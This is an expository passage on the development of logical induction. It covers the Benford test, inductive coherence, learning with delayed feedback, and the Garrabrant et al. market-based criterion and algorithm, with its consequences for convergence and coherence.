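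*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) lists all the sentences in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms for mathematics, and looks for a program that gives the Nth sentence a single probability within a time limit that depends on N. The program passes the Benford test if its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows. This limit is taken over a sequence of different sentences, whereas Demski's theorem is about one sentence and ever more computing time. The conference version, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), explains why this matters. If a claim belongs to a class that has been true 25% of the time, a reasoner with little time should give it a probability of about 0.25, but convergence on each sentence as computing time grows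 does not require this.

A program could pass the test by having the number 0.301 written into it. The generalized test prevents this by covering every sequence of claims whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin to any fast program. The precise condition, which Garrabrant and colleagues call an irreducible pattern with probability p, concerns programs W that select some of the claims in the sequence. If r is the share of true claims among the first m that W selects, then

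|r − p| < c K(W) √(log log m) / √m,

where K(W) is the length of W in bits and c is the same constant for every W and m. Leaving out c and K(W), the bound is about 0.015 for m = 10,000 and 0.0016 for m = 1,000,000. Real coin tosses satisfy the condition with probability 1 for some c. Long programs get a wider margin because there are so many of them that some will select a lucky run by accident. It is a conjecture that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form such a pattern, but any other sequence that grows fast enough and obeys Benford's law would do for the test.

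The algorithm that passes the generalized test looks for a good reference class. For the Nth sentence it tries the probabilities P = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. A short program X proposes a class of similar sentences that includes the Nth, and another short program Y looks for a part of this class in which the frequency is different. The algorithm checks the first Q sentences that both programs accept and that it has time to settle, and finds the share F that are theorems. The score is the larger of

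K(X) and |F − P| √Q / (K(Y) √(log log Q)).

A low score means that the class is simple and the observed frequency is close to P. For each P and Y, the algorithm takes the X with the lowest score. It then finds the highest of these scores across all Y for each P, and outputs the P for which that highest score is smallest.

Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises the pattern. If X is Z and P is p rounded to a multiple of 1/N, the definition of the pattern keeps the score below some constant C for every Y. Now suppose P differs from p by at least ε, and let Y be Z. If X is longer than C bits, the score is already above C. Only finitely many programs are shorter, and for each one that keeps selecting sentences from the pattern, F approaches p while √Q grows, so the score eventually exceeds C as well. So for large N the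 algorithm must output a P within ε of p.

This meets demand 4 for pseudorandom sequences, but the algorithm doesn't connect the probabilities of logically related sentences. Since each sentence gets only one probability, Garrabrant and colleagues study convergence along the sequence ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on. The probabilities tend to 1 if ψ is a theorem, but may not converge if ψ is independent. Garrabrant and colleagues end the 2015 paper by asking whether any program can pass the generalized test and also converge to coherent probabilities, that is, whether demands 1, 2 and 4 can be met together.

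### Inductive coherence

In July 2015 Garrabrant tried to bring the two goals closer together by strengthening coherence in the limit. The result appeared the next year. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, want the reasoner to notice logical relations between claims before it can prove or refute them. They call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n, however long its proof may be. Write ⊥ for a contradiction. A reasoner with probabilities Pₙ on day n is inductively coherent if:

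1. Pₙ(⊥) tends to 0.
2. Pₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence φₙ is quickly computable and each φₙ provably implies φₙ₊₁.
3. Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for each n, it is provable that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

These conditions imply coherence in the limit, because a sequence that repeats one sentence forever is quickly computable. Every sentence implies itself, so condition 2 makes its probability converge. If φ is a theorem, exactly one of φ, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, so conditions 1 and 3 give φ a limiting probability of 1. If φ and ψ exclude each other and χ is "neither φ nor ψ", condition 3 makes the limits for φ, ψ and χ add up to 1, and also the limits for "φ or ψ", χ and ⊥. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the limiting probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of those for φ and ψ, the remaining law of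 coherence.

Sequences whose sentences change from day to day give a stronger result. Let φₙ be "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", for a slow program prg that never outputs anything else. Each φₙ is a theorem, so condition 3, applied to φₙ, ⊥ and ⊥, makes Pₙ(φₙ) tend to 1. The reasoner becomes nearly sure of the nth case by day n, even if running prg(n) takes vastly longer. This is timely learning, and it meets much of demand 3.

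Benya Fallenstein found that a modification of Demski's prior meets the conditions. The process draws random programs instead of single sentences. A program may print sentences forever, and the process keeps its entire output if that output is consistent with the collection. Some finite program prints all the φₙ. Given enough draws, this program is almost certain to come up, and because it prints only theorems, its output is consistent with any consistent collection. Once the process keeps this program, all the φₙ enter the collection together. On day n, the computable approximation runs 2ⁿ programs for 2ⁿ steps each and searches for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2ⁿ. Only finitely many contradictions among the early programs can interfere, and the search eventually finds them all.

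This algorithm is impractical. Calculating its probabilities exactly by brute force on day n would require going through 2^(4ⁿ) combinations of random bits, which is more than 10^308 on day 5. A forum post, *a problem with the modified demski prior*, argues that the prior lacks the good properties of Solomonoff's predictor on empirical problems, though its proof sketch has an admitted gap.

Garrabrant and colleagues also see no reason to expect an inductively coherent reasoner to learn frequencies. Inductive coherence requires the probabilities of the ten possible values of the nth digit of π to add up to nearly 1. Assigning 91% to 7 and 1% to each other digit would satisfy that requirement just as well as assigning 10% to each.

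### Why late feedback defeats expert advice

Garrabrant had meanwhile returned to frequencies, with a stronger version of the Benford test. In a standard machine learning method, a learner combines the predictions of many forecasters, or "experts", and gives more weight to those with smaller losses so far. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert. When feedback is prompt, good methods make the average regret per prediction go to zero. But in mathematics, the answer to a hard question may arrive only after the learner has predicted the answers to a huge number of other questions.

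Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, illustrate the problem with a series of fair coins. The learner predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on, and sees each coin only after making all its predictions about it. The loss is the square of the error. A forecaster who always says 50% does as well as anyone can and loses 1/4 on each prediction, while a gambler who always says 100% heads loses 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails.

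Suppose the first three coins land tails, tails, heads. The gambler has lost 11 in total, and the sensible forecaster has lost 111/4 = 27.75. If the fourth coin lands tails, the totals become 1,011 and 277.75. The latest coin always accounts for about nine tenths of all the predictions, so the forecaster with the lower total keeps changing, and total loss never identifies the better one. If a second gambler always says tails, a learner can keep its regret low only by favoring the correct outcome of every coin, which nobody can do with fair coins. Giving less weight to later predictions helps with these delays but fails if the delays grow faster.

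Such cases can also arise in deterministic problems. For example, a huge number of large simulations might share one hard-to-predict component, and an expert who guessed its behaviour correctly once would seem highly skilled for a long time.

Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a sparse series of predictions, each made after the feedback on the previous one has arrived. In the example, the series contains at most one prediction per coin, so the gambler loses an average of 1/2 per prediction and the sensible forecaster 1/4, and the gap between their total losses grows steadily. EvOp scores each forecaster against its most successful rival, with a handicap for those further down the list, and copies the one with the best score. If some forecaster on the list makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to the same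 values. Unlike in the Benford test, these values need not be a single frequency.

The theorem holds only if the list includes an optimal forecaster. Convergence can also be extremely slow, because the sparse series may have enormous gaps. The proof is about random outcomes, and extending it to mathematics would require a definition of what looks random to forecasters with limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues did not have a satisfactory one. They also had no reason to expect that EvOp's probabilities for "this computation outputs 1" and its negation would add up to about 1.

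### One program, two ways to lose money

The two lines of work can fail on the same problem. Suppose a slow program prg outputs 0 or 1 for every input n. When n is even, the outputs look like tosses of a coin that gives 1 with probability 30%. When n is odd, they have no stable frequency, and no available forecaster predicts them optimally.

A reasoner that learns only frequencies correctly assigns 30% to "prg(n)=1" and 70% to "prg(n)=0" when n is even. When n is odd, it may assign 80% to both claims because it doesn't relate them to each other. An inductively coherent reasoner makes the two probabilities add up to nearly 1 in every case, but for even n it may keep assigning 90% to "prg(n)=1", which is true only 30% of the time, and 10% to "prg(n)=0".

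Suppose both reasoners trade at their own probabilities, and a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. For each odd n, someone can sell the frequency learner one share in each claim for a total of $1.60 and pay out exactly $1, making a certain profit of 60 cents. For each even n, someone can sell the inductively coherent reasoner a share in "prg(n)=1" for 90 cents and pay out 30 cents on average, making an average profit of 60 cents.

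Garrabrant saw this connection in February 2016 while walking to work, according to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. In this setup, a gambler starts with finite wealth, sees the reasoner's probabilities each day, and bets whenever they like. If the reasoner fails the Benford test, one type of gambler can make unlimited gains, and if its limiting probabilities are not coherent, another type can. A reasoner that neither type can exploit must therefore pass the test and be coherent in the limit. Jessica Taylor suggested considering only gamblers whose bets vary continuously with the prices. The same day, she and Garrabrant showed that there is a market that no such gambler can exploit, and that resisting these gamblers is enough to guarantee both properties. That first algorithm already had basically all the properties in the final paper, and the group spent the next six months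 tidying the theory.

In April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* still described finding a unified method as the remaining problem, and said that the methods for each subproblem did not seem to help with the other. For much of that spring and summer, MIRI had not decided whether to make logical induction public.

The table lists the guarantees of the earlier proposals on the first four demands.

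| Proposal | 1: computable | 2: coherent in the limit | 3: roughly coherent along the way | 4: matches frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's prior, 2012 | Yes, by approximation | Yes | Only once it finds a proof | No guarantee |
| Christiano's report, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Only for implications already proved | No guarantee |
| Benford test algorithm, 2015 | Yes | No guarantee | No guarantee | Yes, for pseudorandom sequences |
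| Modified Demski prior, 2016 | Yes, by approximation | Yes | Yes, for quickly computable patterns | No guarantee |
| EvOp, 2016 | Yes | No guarantee | No guarantee | Yes, for random outcomes with an optimal forecaster on the list |

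## September 2016: the logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

In September 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues published the definition and the algorithm, both based on Garrabrant's idea about gamblers. The reasoner posts a price for every sentence each day and must buy or sell at that price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner meets the definition if no efficient method of trading can make unlimited money from it at limited risk.

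### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, ..., one for each day. Each list gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1, which must be a rational number so that a program can write it down exactly. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, anyone can buy or sell shares of φ for 75 cents on day n, and the reasoner's probability for φ that day is 75%. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence, in which the reasoner fills in one column a day. Recording the probabilities this way separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a much longer sum to tell whether it is even.

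A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ consists of all theorems of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can consult this process but should not have to wait for it.

The value of a share depends on the world, and the definition of coherence includes only worlds that do not contradict the theory. No program can identify those worlds in general, so Garrabrant and colleagues instead test whether a world is consistent with Dₙ, which means that it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the meaning of "not", "and", "or" and "if". They call an assessment of a trader's wealth plausible on day n if it comes from such a world, and we will call the world itself plausible too.

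No plausible world makes both φ and "not φ" true. But some plausible worlds make "1+1=2" false, and others make prg(7) equal to both 0 and 1, until the process releases theorems that rule them out. A program can carry out the test for any finite number of sentences by trying every combination of truth values for their basic parts. It treats a sentence that begins with "for every x" as a single part.

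### Traders

A trader is a rule that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy lists some sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares to buy of each, where a negative number means selling. The formulas may use prices from any day up to and including the current one. They combine these prices by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by zero, so the number of shares always varies continuously with the prices.

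In one such strategy, a trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ". The trader buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, with that number equal to the price gap in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 60 cents, the trader buys 0.2 shares of φ for 8 cents and sells 0.2 shares of "not not φ" for 12 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 4 cents.

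Other trades leave some risk. Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader who buys four shares of "1+1=2", sells three of "1+1≠2" and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture pays a net $2.47. Once the deductive process has released "1+1=2", these holdings are worth $3 in plausible worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 where it is false, so the trader gains at least 53 cents.

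The criterion concerns only traders that can write down their formulas for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit mainly for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit would give reasoners that run faster but are less capable.

### Exploitation

Let Tᵢ stand for a trader's purchases and sales on day i, including the cash that changes hands. For a world W, let W(T₁ + T₂ + ... + Tₙ) be the trader's net worth on day n if W is the true world. The trader exploits the market if the set

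{ W(T₁ + T₂ + ... + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, ..., and W is consistent with Dₙ }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The lower bound means that some fixed sum covers the trader's losses on every day and in every world that is plausible on that day. The missing upper bound means that for any amount, however large, there is a day on which some plausible world makes the trader richer than that.

The simplest example is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose the theorem is proved on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, all of which is lost in plausible worlds where 1+1 is not 2. The proof rules out those worlds, so on day 10 the trader holds ten shares worth $10 that it bought for $5. It gains another 50 cents each day after that. Because its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and rises without limit, the trader exploits the market.

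A trader can also profit from sentences that PA cannot prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process has released "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever. For example, φ could be "PA is consistent" and ψ its negation. Exactly one of them is then true in every plausible world from the first day, so the trader does not have to wait for the deductive process to release anything.

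### The criterion and the Dutch book

A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process, meaning that no polynomial-time trader exploits it. In slides from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues express this condition by requiring that if a trader's lowest plausible worth is above minus infinity, its highest is below plus infinity. They also describe the method as "a financial solution to the computer science problem of metamathematics".

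The main theorem is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Every theory whose axioms a program can list therefore has one too.

The criterion weakens the Dutch book argument of Ramsey and de Finetti. In that argument, the bookie may know any logical fact, and a reasoner is irrational if it would accept even one set of bets that is certain to lose money. The logical induction criterion requires the bookie to construct its bets in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with part of the inspiration for this limit, because he argued in 2013 that computational complexity theory must play a role in logical uncertainty.

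A limited loss also no longer disqualifies a reasoner. Some trader has the 87,653rd digit of π written into its program, and if the market prices the correct value at 10 cents, this trader makes 90 cents on every share. It exploits the market only if its profits can grow without limit. A reasoner may therefore lose money on this digit for a thousand days and still be a logical inductor, as long as it eventually raises the price.

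The logical induction criterion is stricter than the Dutch book argument in one respect. A Dutch book must make the reasoner lose money in every possible world, whereas a trader exploits the market if its gains are unlimited in worlds that remain plausible. For example, a trader exploits the market if it spends less than a dollar in total and accumulates, without limit, shares of a sentence that the deductive process never refutes, even if the sentence is false.

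The criterion also rules out a reasoner that Hacking's weaker condition allowed, one that keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 90 cents. A trader can sell it one share, wait until the digit is known, and then sell the next. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader makes an average of 80 cents per share, and its losses stay limited because it never has more than one bet open.

### MarketMaker: prices at which a trader cannot gain

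The algorithm used to prove the theorem has three parts. The first, MarketMaker, takes a single strategy for the day and finds prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing.

In a market with one sentence, φ, at price p, one trader buys 0.5·(0.9 − p) shares, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above that price. Another buys 0.25·(0.3 − p) shares. MarketMaker treats the two as one trader whose demand is the sum, 0.525 − 0.75p.

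| Price of φ | First trader buys | Second trader buys | Net demand | Most they can gain together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 0.150 | −0.075 | 0.075 | 3 cents, if φ is true |
| $0.70 | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0 | nothing |
| $0.80 | 0.050 | −0.125 | −0.075 | 6 cents, if φ is false |

At 70 cents, one trader buys as many shares as the other sells. Whether φ turns out true or false, one gains what the other loses, and the market loses nothing. The price is a weighted average of the two traders' opinions, 0.9 and 0.3, with the first counted twice because that trader trades twice as heavily. If the traders wanted to buy on balance at every price, MarketMaker would set the price at $1, the most a share can be worth, and if they wanted to sell on balance at every price, it would set the price at $0.

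The single-sentence case of this step predates logical induction. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, describes a game in which a forecaster announces the probability of an event and a sceptic bets against it. Before each forecast, the sceptic must reveal its bet as a continuous function of the probability. The forecaster then picks a probability at which the sceptic bets nothing, or picks 1 or 0 if no such probability exists, and the sceptic's capital never grows. Any law of probability expressible as a continuous betting strategy therefore yields a forecasting method that obeys it. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, traces the idea to a 1976 paper by Leonid Levin.

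### Why trades must be continuous

The prices depend on the trades, and the trades depend on the prices. Unless the trades vary continuously with the prices, there may be no prices that rule out a large gain for the trader. For example, a trader might buy one share of φ if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sell one. It gains more than 50 cents if it buys and φ is true, and at least 50 cents if it sells and φ is false. If φ is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, the trader would make one of these gains every time.

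A continuous version of this trader buys one share at 49 cents, sells one at 51 cents, and shifts smoothly from buying to selling in between, doing nothing at 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as limited eyesight, since a trader can see the prices but cannot react sharply to an arbitrarily small difference between them.

Vovk and colleagues discuss the same restriction in connection with an older impossibility argument by the statistician Philip Dawid. Suppose an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below 0.5. Every forecast below 0.5 is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so no forecaster can be well calibrated on both sides of 0.5. A defensive forecaster's probabilities move towards 0.5 in this situation. Someone who can measure them only with limited precision cannot tell which side of 0.5 they are on, and so cannot detect the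 miscalibration.

### From one sentence to many

With many sentences, a trader's demand for one may depend on the prices of all the others, and the prices have to come out right together. Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting a whole list of prices at once:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ that the trader buys at the old prices,

cut off at 0 and 1. The rule adds shares to dollars, which makes no economic sense, but it has the right fixed points. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The possible price lists for k sentences form a k-dimensional cube, and the rule is continuous because the trades are. So there is a list of prices that the rule does not change.

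At these prices, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is already $1, since otherwise the rule would raise the price. It sells a sentence only if the price is already $0. A share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0, so the trade makes no profit in any world.

Repeating the adjustment does not always lead to the fixed point. It does for the two traders above, where a starting price of 0.60 becomes 0.675, then about 0.694, and approaches 0.70. But if the net demand were 3·(0.7 − p), the price would go from 0.60 to 0.90, 0.30, 1 and 0.10, and then alternate between 1 and 0.10 forever.

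MarketMaker instead searches through all lists of fractions until it finds one at which the day's trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. It needs this allowance because the exact fixed point may not be a fraction. For example, a trader that buys 0.5 − p² shares stops buying at p = √0.5 = 0.70710..., which is not a fraction. At a price of 0.707 it buys about 0.00015 shares and can gain less than a hundredth of a cent. By continuity, some list of fractions close to the fixed point always meets the limit, so the search ends. Checking a list takes finite time because only the truth values of the sentences in the trade matter.

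Over all days the trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar, so it cannot exploit the market. The nearest earlier result again comes from defensive forecasting. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, extends the game to events with many possible outcomes. They also need a fixed-point theorem for this extension, whereas they call the mathematics of the original version trivial.

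### Budgeter: a limit on each trader's losses

MarketMaker keeps one trader from profiting, but there are infinitely many traders. Adding them all up with smaller and smaller weights, and applying MarketMaker to the sum, fails if some of them lose too much. Suppose that one trader gains $1 a day and has a weight of 1/2, while another loses $5 a day and has a weight of 1/4. The weighted sum loses 75 cents a day, so MarketMaker can keep it from profiting while the first trader goes on exploiting the market.

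Budgeter prevents this by making sure that a trader never loses more than a fixed budget of b dollars in any plausible world. If the original trader's worth has already fallen to −b or lower in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter stops its trades for good. Otherwise it multiplies all of the day's trades by the smallest value, over the plausible worlds W, of

1 / max(1, loss / remainder).

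Here "loss" is what the day's trade would lose in W, and "remainder" is what is left of the budget in W, which is b + W(T₁ + ... + Tₙ₋₁). Suppose the budget is $2, the trader has already lost $1.50 in some plausible world, and the new trade would lose another $1 there. The remainder is 50 cents and the loss is twice that, so Budgeter halves the trade, unless another world requires a smaller one.

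The day's loss depends on the day's prices, so this factor must be continuous in them, and it is. The rule that stops a trader permanently is discontinuous, but it depends only on earlier prices, which are already fixed. If a trader's worth always stays above −b, Budgeter leaves all its trades unchanged. Every trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so a large enough budget leaves its trades unchanged.

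### TradingFirm: all traders at once

TradingFirm combines all polynomial-time traders into one. It first needs a list of them, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a program always finishes in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard trick of pairing every program with every polynomial. On day n, the program runs for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows. If it produces a valid strategy in that time, the pair trades accordingly, and otherwise it does nothing. The pairs therefore list exactly the polynomial-time traders.

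On day n the firm uses the first n traders on the list. It cannot know in advance how large a loss a trader may have to survive before it succeeds, so it includes a version of each trader for every budget of 1, 2, 3 and so on dollars. The version of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b), and the firm's strategy is

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · (trader k with budget b).

The version with budget b can cost the firm at most b · 2^(−k−b) dollars. Over all k and b these amounts add up to $2, so all the bad traders together can never cost the firm more than that.

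A successful trader, by contrast, contributes a fixed share of its unlimited gains. Suppose the tenth trader exploits the market and never loses as much as $5. Its version with a $5 budget has a weight of 2⁻¹⁵, or 1/32,768. When that version is a million dollars ahead in some plausible world, it adds about $30 to the firm's worth there, while the rest of the firm can lose at most $2. The firm did not use this trader during the first nine days, but that changes the total only by a fixed amount.

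The sum over budgets has infinitely many terms, but a program can calculate it. Whatever the prices, the first n traders can lose only a limited amount by day n, and the program can calculate a limit on those losses from the traders' formulas. Budgets above that limit leave a trader unchanged, so the program can add their weights into a single number.

### Why the three parts prove the theorem

Each day's prices come from running MarketMaker against TradingFirm:

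Pₙ = MarketMakerₙ(TradingFirmₙ(P₁, ..., Pₙ₋₁), P₁, ..., Pₙ₋₁).

TradingFirm computes its strategy for day n from the earlier prices alone, and MarketMaker then finds the new prices, so the calculation is not circular. The proof that the result is a logical inductor is short.

1. Suppose that some polynomial-time trader exploits the market. It has a place k on TradingFirm's list.
2. Its losses always stay below some whole number of dollars b, so Budgeter does not interfere with the version that has this budget.
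3. The firm's worth is then at least 2^(−k−b) times the trader's worth, minus a fixed amount. The firm's losses are limited and its gains are not, so the firm exploits the market too.
4. But MarketMaker chose the prices so that the firm gains less than $1 in total in any world. This is a contradiction, so no such trader exists.

The proof does not require finding the successful trader or knowing how long its success would have taken to show. The algorithm also does not reason about mathematics directly. MarketMaker does not use the deductive process, since its guarantee covers every world, including contradictory ones. Theorems affect the prices only through Budgeter. When the deductive process outputs a theorem, the worlds where it is false no longer count, and traders that sold it have lost money in all the worlds that remain. They then have less to trade with and so less influence on later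 prices. In the example with two traders, if the one that values φ at 90 cents runs out of money and the other does not, the price drops from 70 cents to 30.

Researchers already knew that a market can learn in this way. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied traders who each bet the fraction of their wealth that would make it grow fastest in the long run if their own probabilities were right. The market price is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If two equally rich traders give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the price is 0.60. If the event happens, the first trader ends up with 75% of the money, and the price for the next such event is 0.75. Someone who began by thinking each trader equally likely to be right would make the same shift using Bayes' theorem.

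Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that the market does nearly as well as its best trader on any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses. They measure errors by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a thousand traders start with equal wealth, the market's total error exceeds that of the best trader by at most ln 1000, or about 6.9, however many events there are. The weights 2^(−k−b) in TradingFirm play a similar role to the traders' starting wealth.

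In that market, every event is settled and its bets are paid before the next round of betting. A bet on a mathematical sentence may stay open for a very long time, or forever if the sentence is independent, and traders can use the logical connections between sentences. Exploitation is therefore defined by the value of a trader's holdings in plausible worlds rather than the money it has collected. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as extending this earlier work to all the sentences of a formal language.

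### An algorithm built for two demands

Unlike Demski's process, the new algorithm has no component that keeps sentences consistent, and unlike the Benford test algorithm, it has none that looks for frequencies. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats only demand 1, that a program can do the work, and demand 12, that nobody can in practice run a Dutch book against the reasoner, as design goals. Demands 2 to 11 follow from the criterion.

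The trader that compares φ with "not not φ" shows how such a consequence can arise. If a market left the two prices 20 cents apart for ever, this trader would gain 4 cents a day without risk, and so exploit the market. A logical inductor therefore cannot leave them apart for ever, although the algorithm contains no rule about double negation. The argument applies to every market that meets the criterion, however it sets its prices.

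This makes it much easier to prove that the twelve demands can be met together. The proof only has to derive each of the other demands from the criterion, so the algorithm's designer doesn't have to balance coherence against frequencies or self-trust against calibration. The algorithm's early prices can still be absurd. On day n it gives a price of zero to every sentence that none of the first n traders on its list trades, even if that sentence is "1+1=2".

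## Which demands follow from the criterion

Demands 2 to 9 all follow from the logical induction criterion by the same kind of argument. Suppose a market's prices keep violating a demand by some fixed margin. The proof describes a trader that repeatedly profits from this failure while its possible losses stay limited. If a program can write down the trader's formulas in polynomial time, the trader exploits the market, so the market was not a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of the theorems below this way.

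### Convergence

The price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ). Suppose instead that the price fell to 40 cents and rose back to 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share at 40 cents, sell it at 60, and wait for the next dip. Each round would earn 20 cents with at most 40 cents at risk, and the trader could repeat this forever. Any price that fails to converge must swing between some pair of levels in this way.

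The two levels are constants in the trader's program, and the right ones for a given market may be unknown. This doesn't matter, because there is a trader for every pair of levels and the criterion applies to all of them.

The trader still needs two repairs. Its trades must vary continuously with the price, so it buys nothing at 45 cents, a whole share at 40, and a proportionate fraction in between. It sells in the same gradual way between 55 and 60 cents. It also has to limit its holdings. A trader that bought 10 shares before selling them, then 100, then 1,000, would profit on every batch, but its possible losses would grow without limit and it would not count as exploiting the market. The repaired trader therefore never holds less than zero shares or more than one. Its cash is always at least

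−0.50 + 0.05 × (total shares bought and sold so far),

which grows without limit as long as the price keeps swinging. Similar repairs work in the other proofs, so the traders below appear in their simpler, discontinuous form.

### Coherence in the limit

Demand 2 requires the limiting probabilities to be coherent. Gaifman showed in 1964 that probabilities are coherent if theorems have probability 1, sentences the theory refutes have probability 0, and the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the probabilities of φ and ψ whenever the theory proves that the two exclude each other.

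If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the deductive process had established it and then buy one share every day, gaining about 10 cents each time. If a refuted sentence kept a positive price, a trader could sell a share of it every day. For the third condition, suppose φ and ψ settle at 30 and 40 cents but "φ or ψ" settles at 80. Once the deductive process has shown that φ and ψ exclude each other, a trader can sell one share of "φ or ψ" and buy one share each of φ and ψ every day. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps about 10 cents a day. This works even if neither φ nor ψ can be proved or refuted and no share ever pays out.

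Demski's 2012 prior was already coherent in the limit. Logical inductors improve on it mainly in how they treat sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Suppose that a program can write down the nth sentence φₙ of a sequence in time polynomial in n. Then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 if every sentence in the sequence is a theorem, and to 0 if the theory refutes every one.

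The slow program prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Let φₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". The deductive process may not release φₙ until long after day n, when it has finished running prg(n). If the price of φₙ on day n were below 90 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could buy one such share, wait for the proof, collect more than 10 cents of profit, and then look for the next sentence priced that low, never risking more than a dollar. The waits may be enormous, but each one ends, and the criterion has no time limit on profits.

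The trader must detect when its share has paid out, but it has only polynomial time each day, and the deductive process may be slow to run. On day n it therefore simulates the process for a limited number of steps and treats a sentence as open until the simulation settles it. This may delay detection, but it never causes the trader to treat an unsettled sentence as settled.

In their slides of August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the proofs can be arbitrarily long. For any computable function f, there is a sentence G(n) that the theory proves equivalent to "G(n) has no proof of f(n) characters or fewer". A proof that short would also refute G(n), so a consistent theory has none. The theory can prove G(n) by checking every candidate up to that length, but the resulting proof is longer than f(n) characters. Writing G(n) down takes almost no time, so its price on day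 n tends to $1 however fast f grows. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

Comparing the nth sentence with the nth day is a convention. If a sequence is quickly computable, so is the one that consists of its 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th sentences and so on, and the theorem applies to that one too. The price also stays near 1 on all later days. More generally, for any quickly computable sequence of sentences,

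lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf (sup over m ≥ n of Pₘ(φₙ)).

The lim inf of a sequence is the highest level for which, given any fixed margin, the sequence falls short by more than that margin only finitely often. The supremum on the right is the peak price of φₙ from day n onwards. So if every φₙ reaches 70 cents some time after day n, then for large n it already costs nearly 70 cents on day n. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying early and selling at the peak.

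These results hold for all large enough n, but they don't indicate how large n must be, so they don't show how long the learning takes. They also concern patterns, so a single theorem that belongs to no pattern the market has picked up yet may stay badly priced for a long time.

### Approximate coherence

As n varies, the sentences "prg(n)=0", "prg(n)=1" and "prg(n)=2" form three sequences, none of which need consist only of theorems. But for each n, the theory proves that exactly one of the three sentences is true, so the sum of their prices on day n tends to 1, whether or not anyone has run prg(n). The same holds for any fixed number of quickly computable sequences if the theory proves, for each n, that exactly one of their nth sentences is true.

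Suppose the three sentences about the output of prg(n) were priced at 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and pay out $1 once the deductive process had shown that exactly one of the sentences is true. If the prices added up to 80 cents, the trader would buy one share of each instead. Either way, it would earn 20 cents without having to predict what prg(n) outputs.

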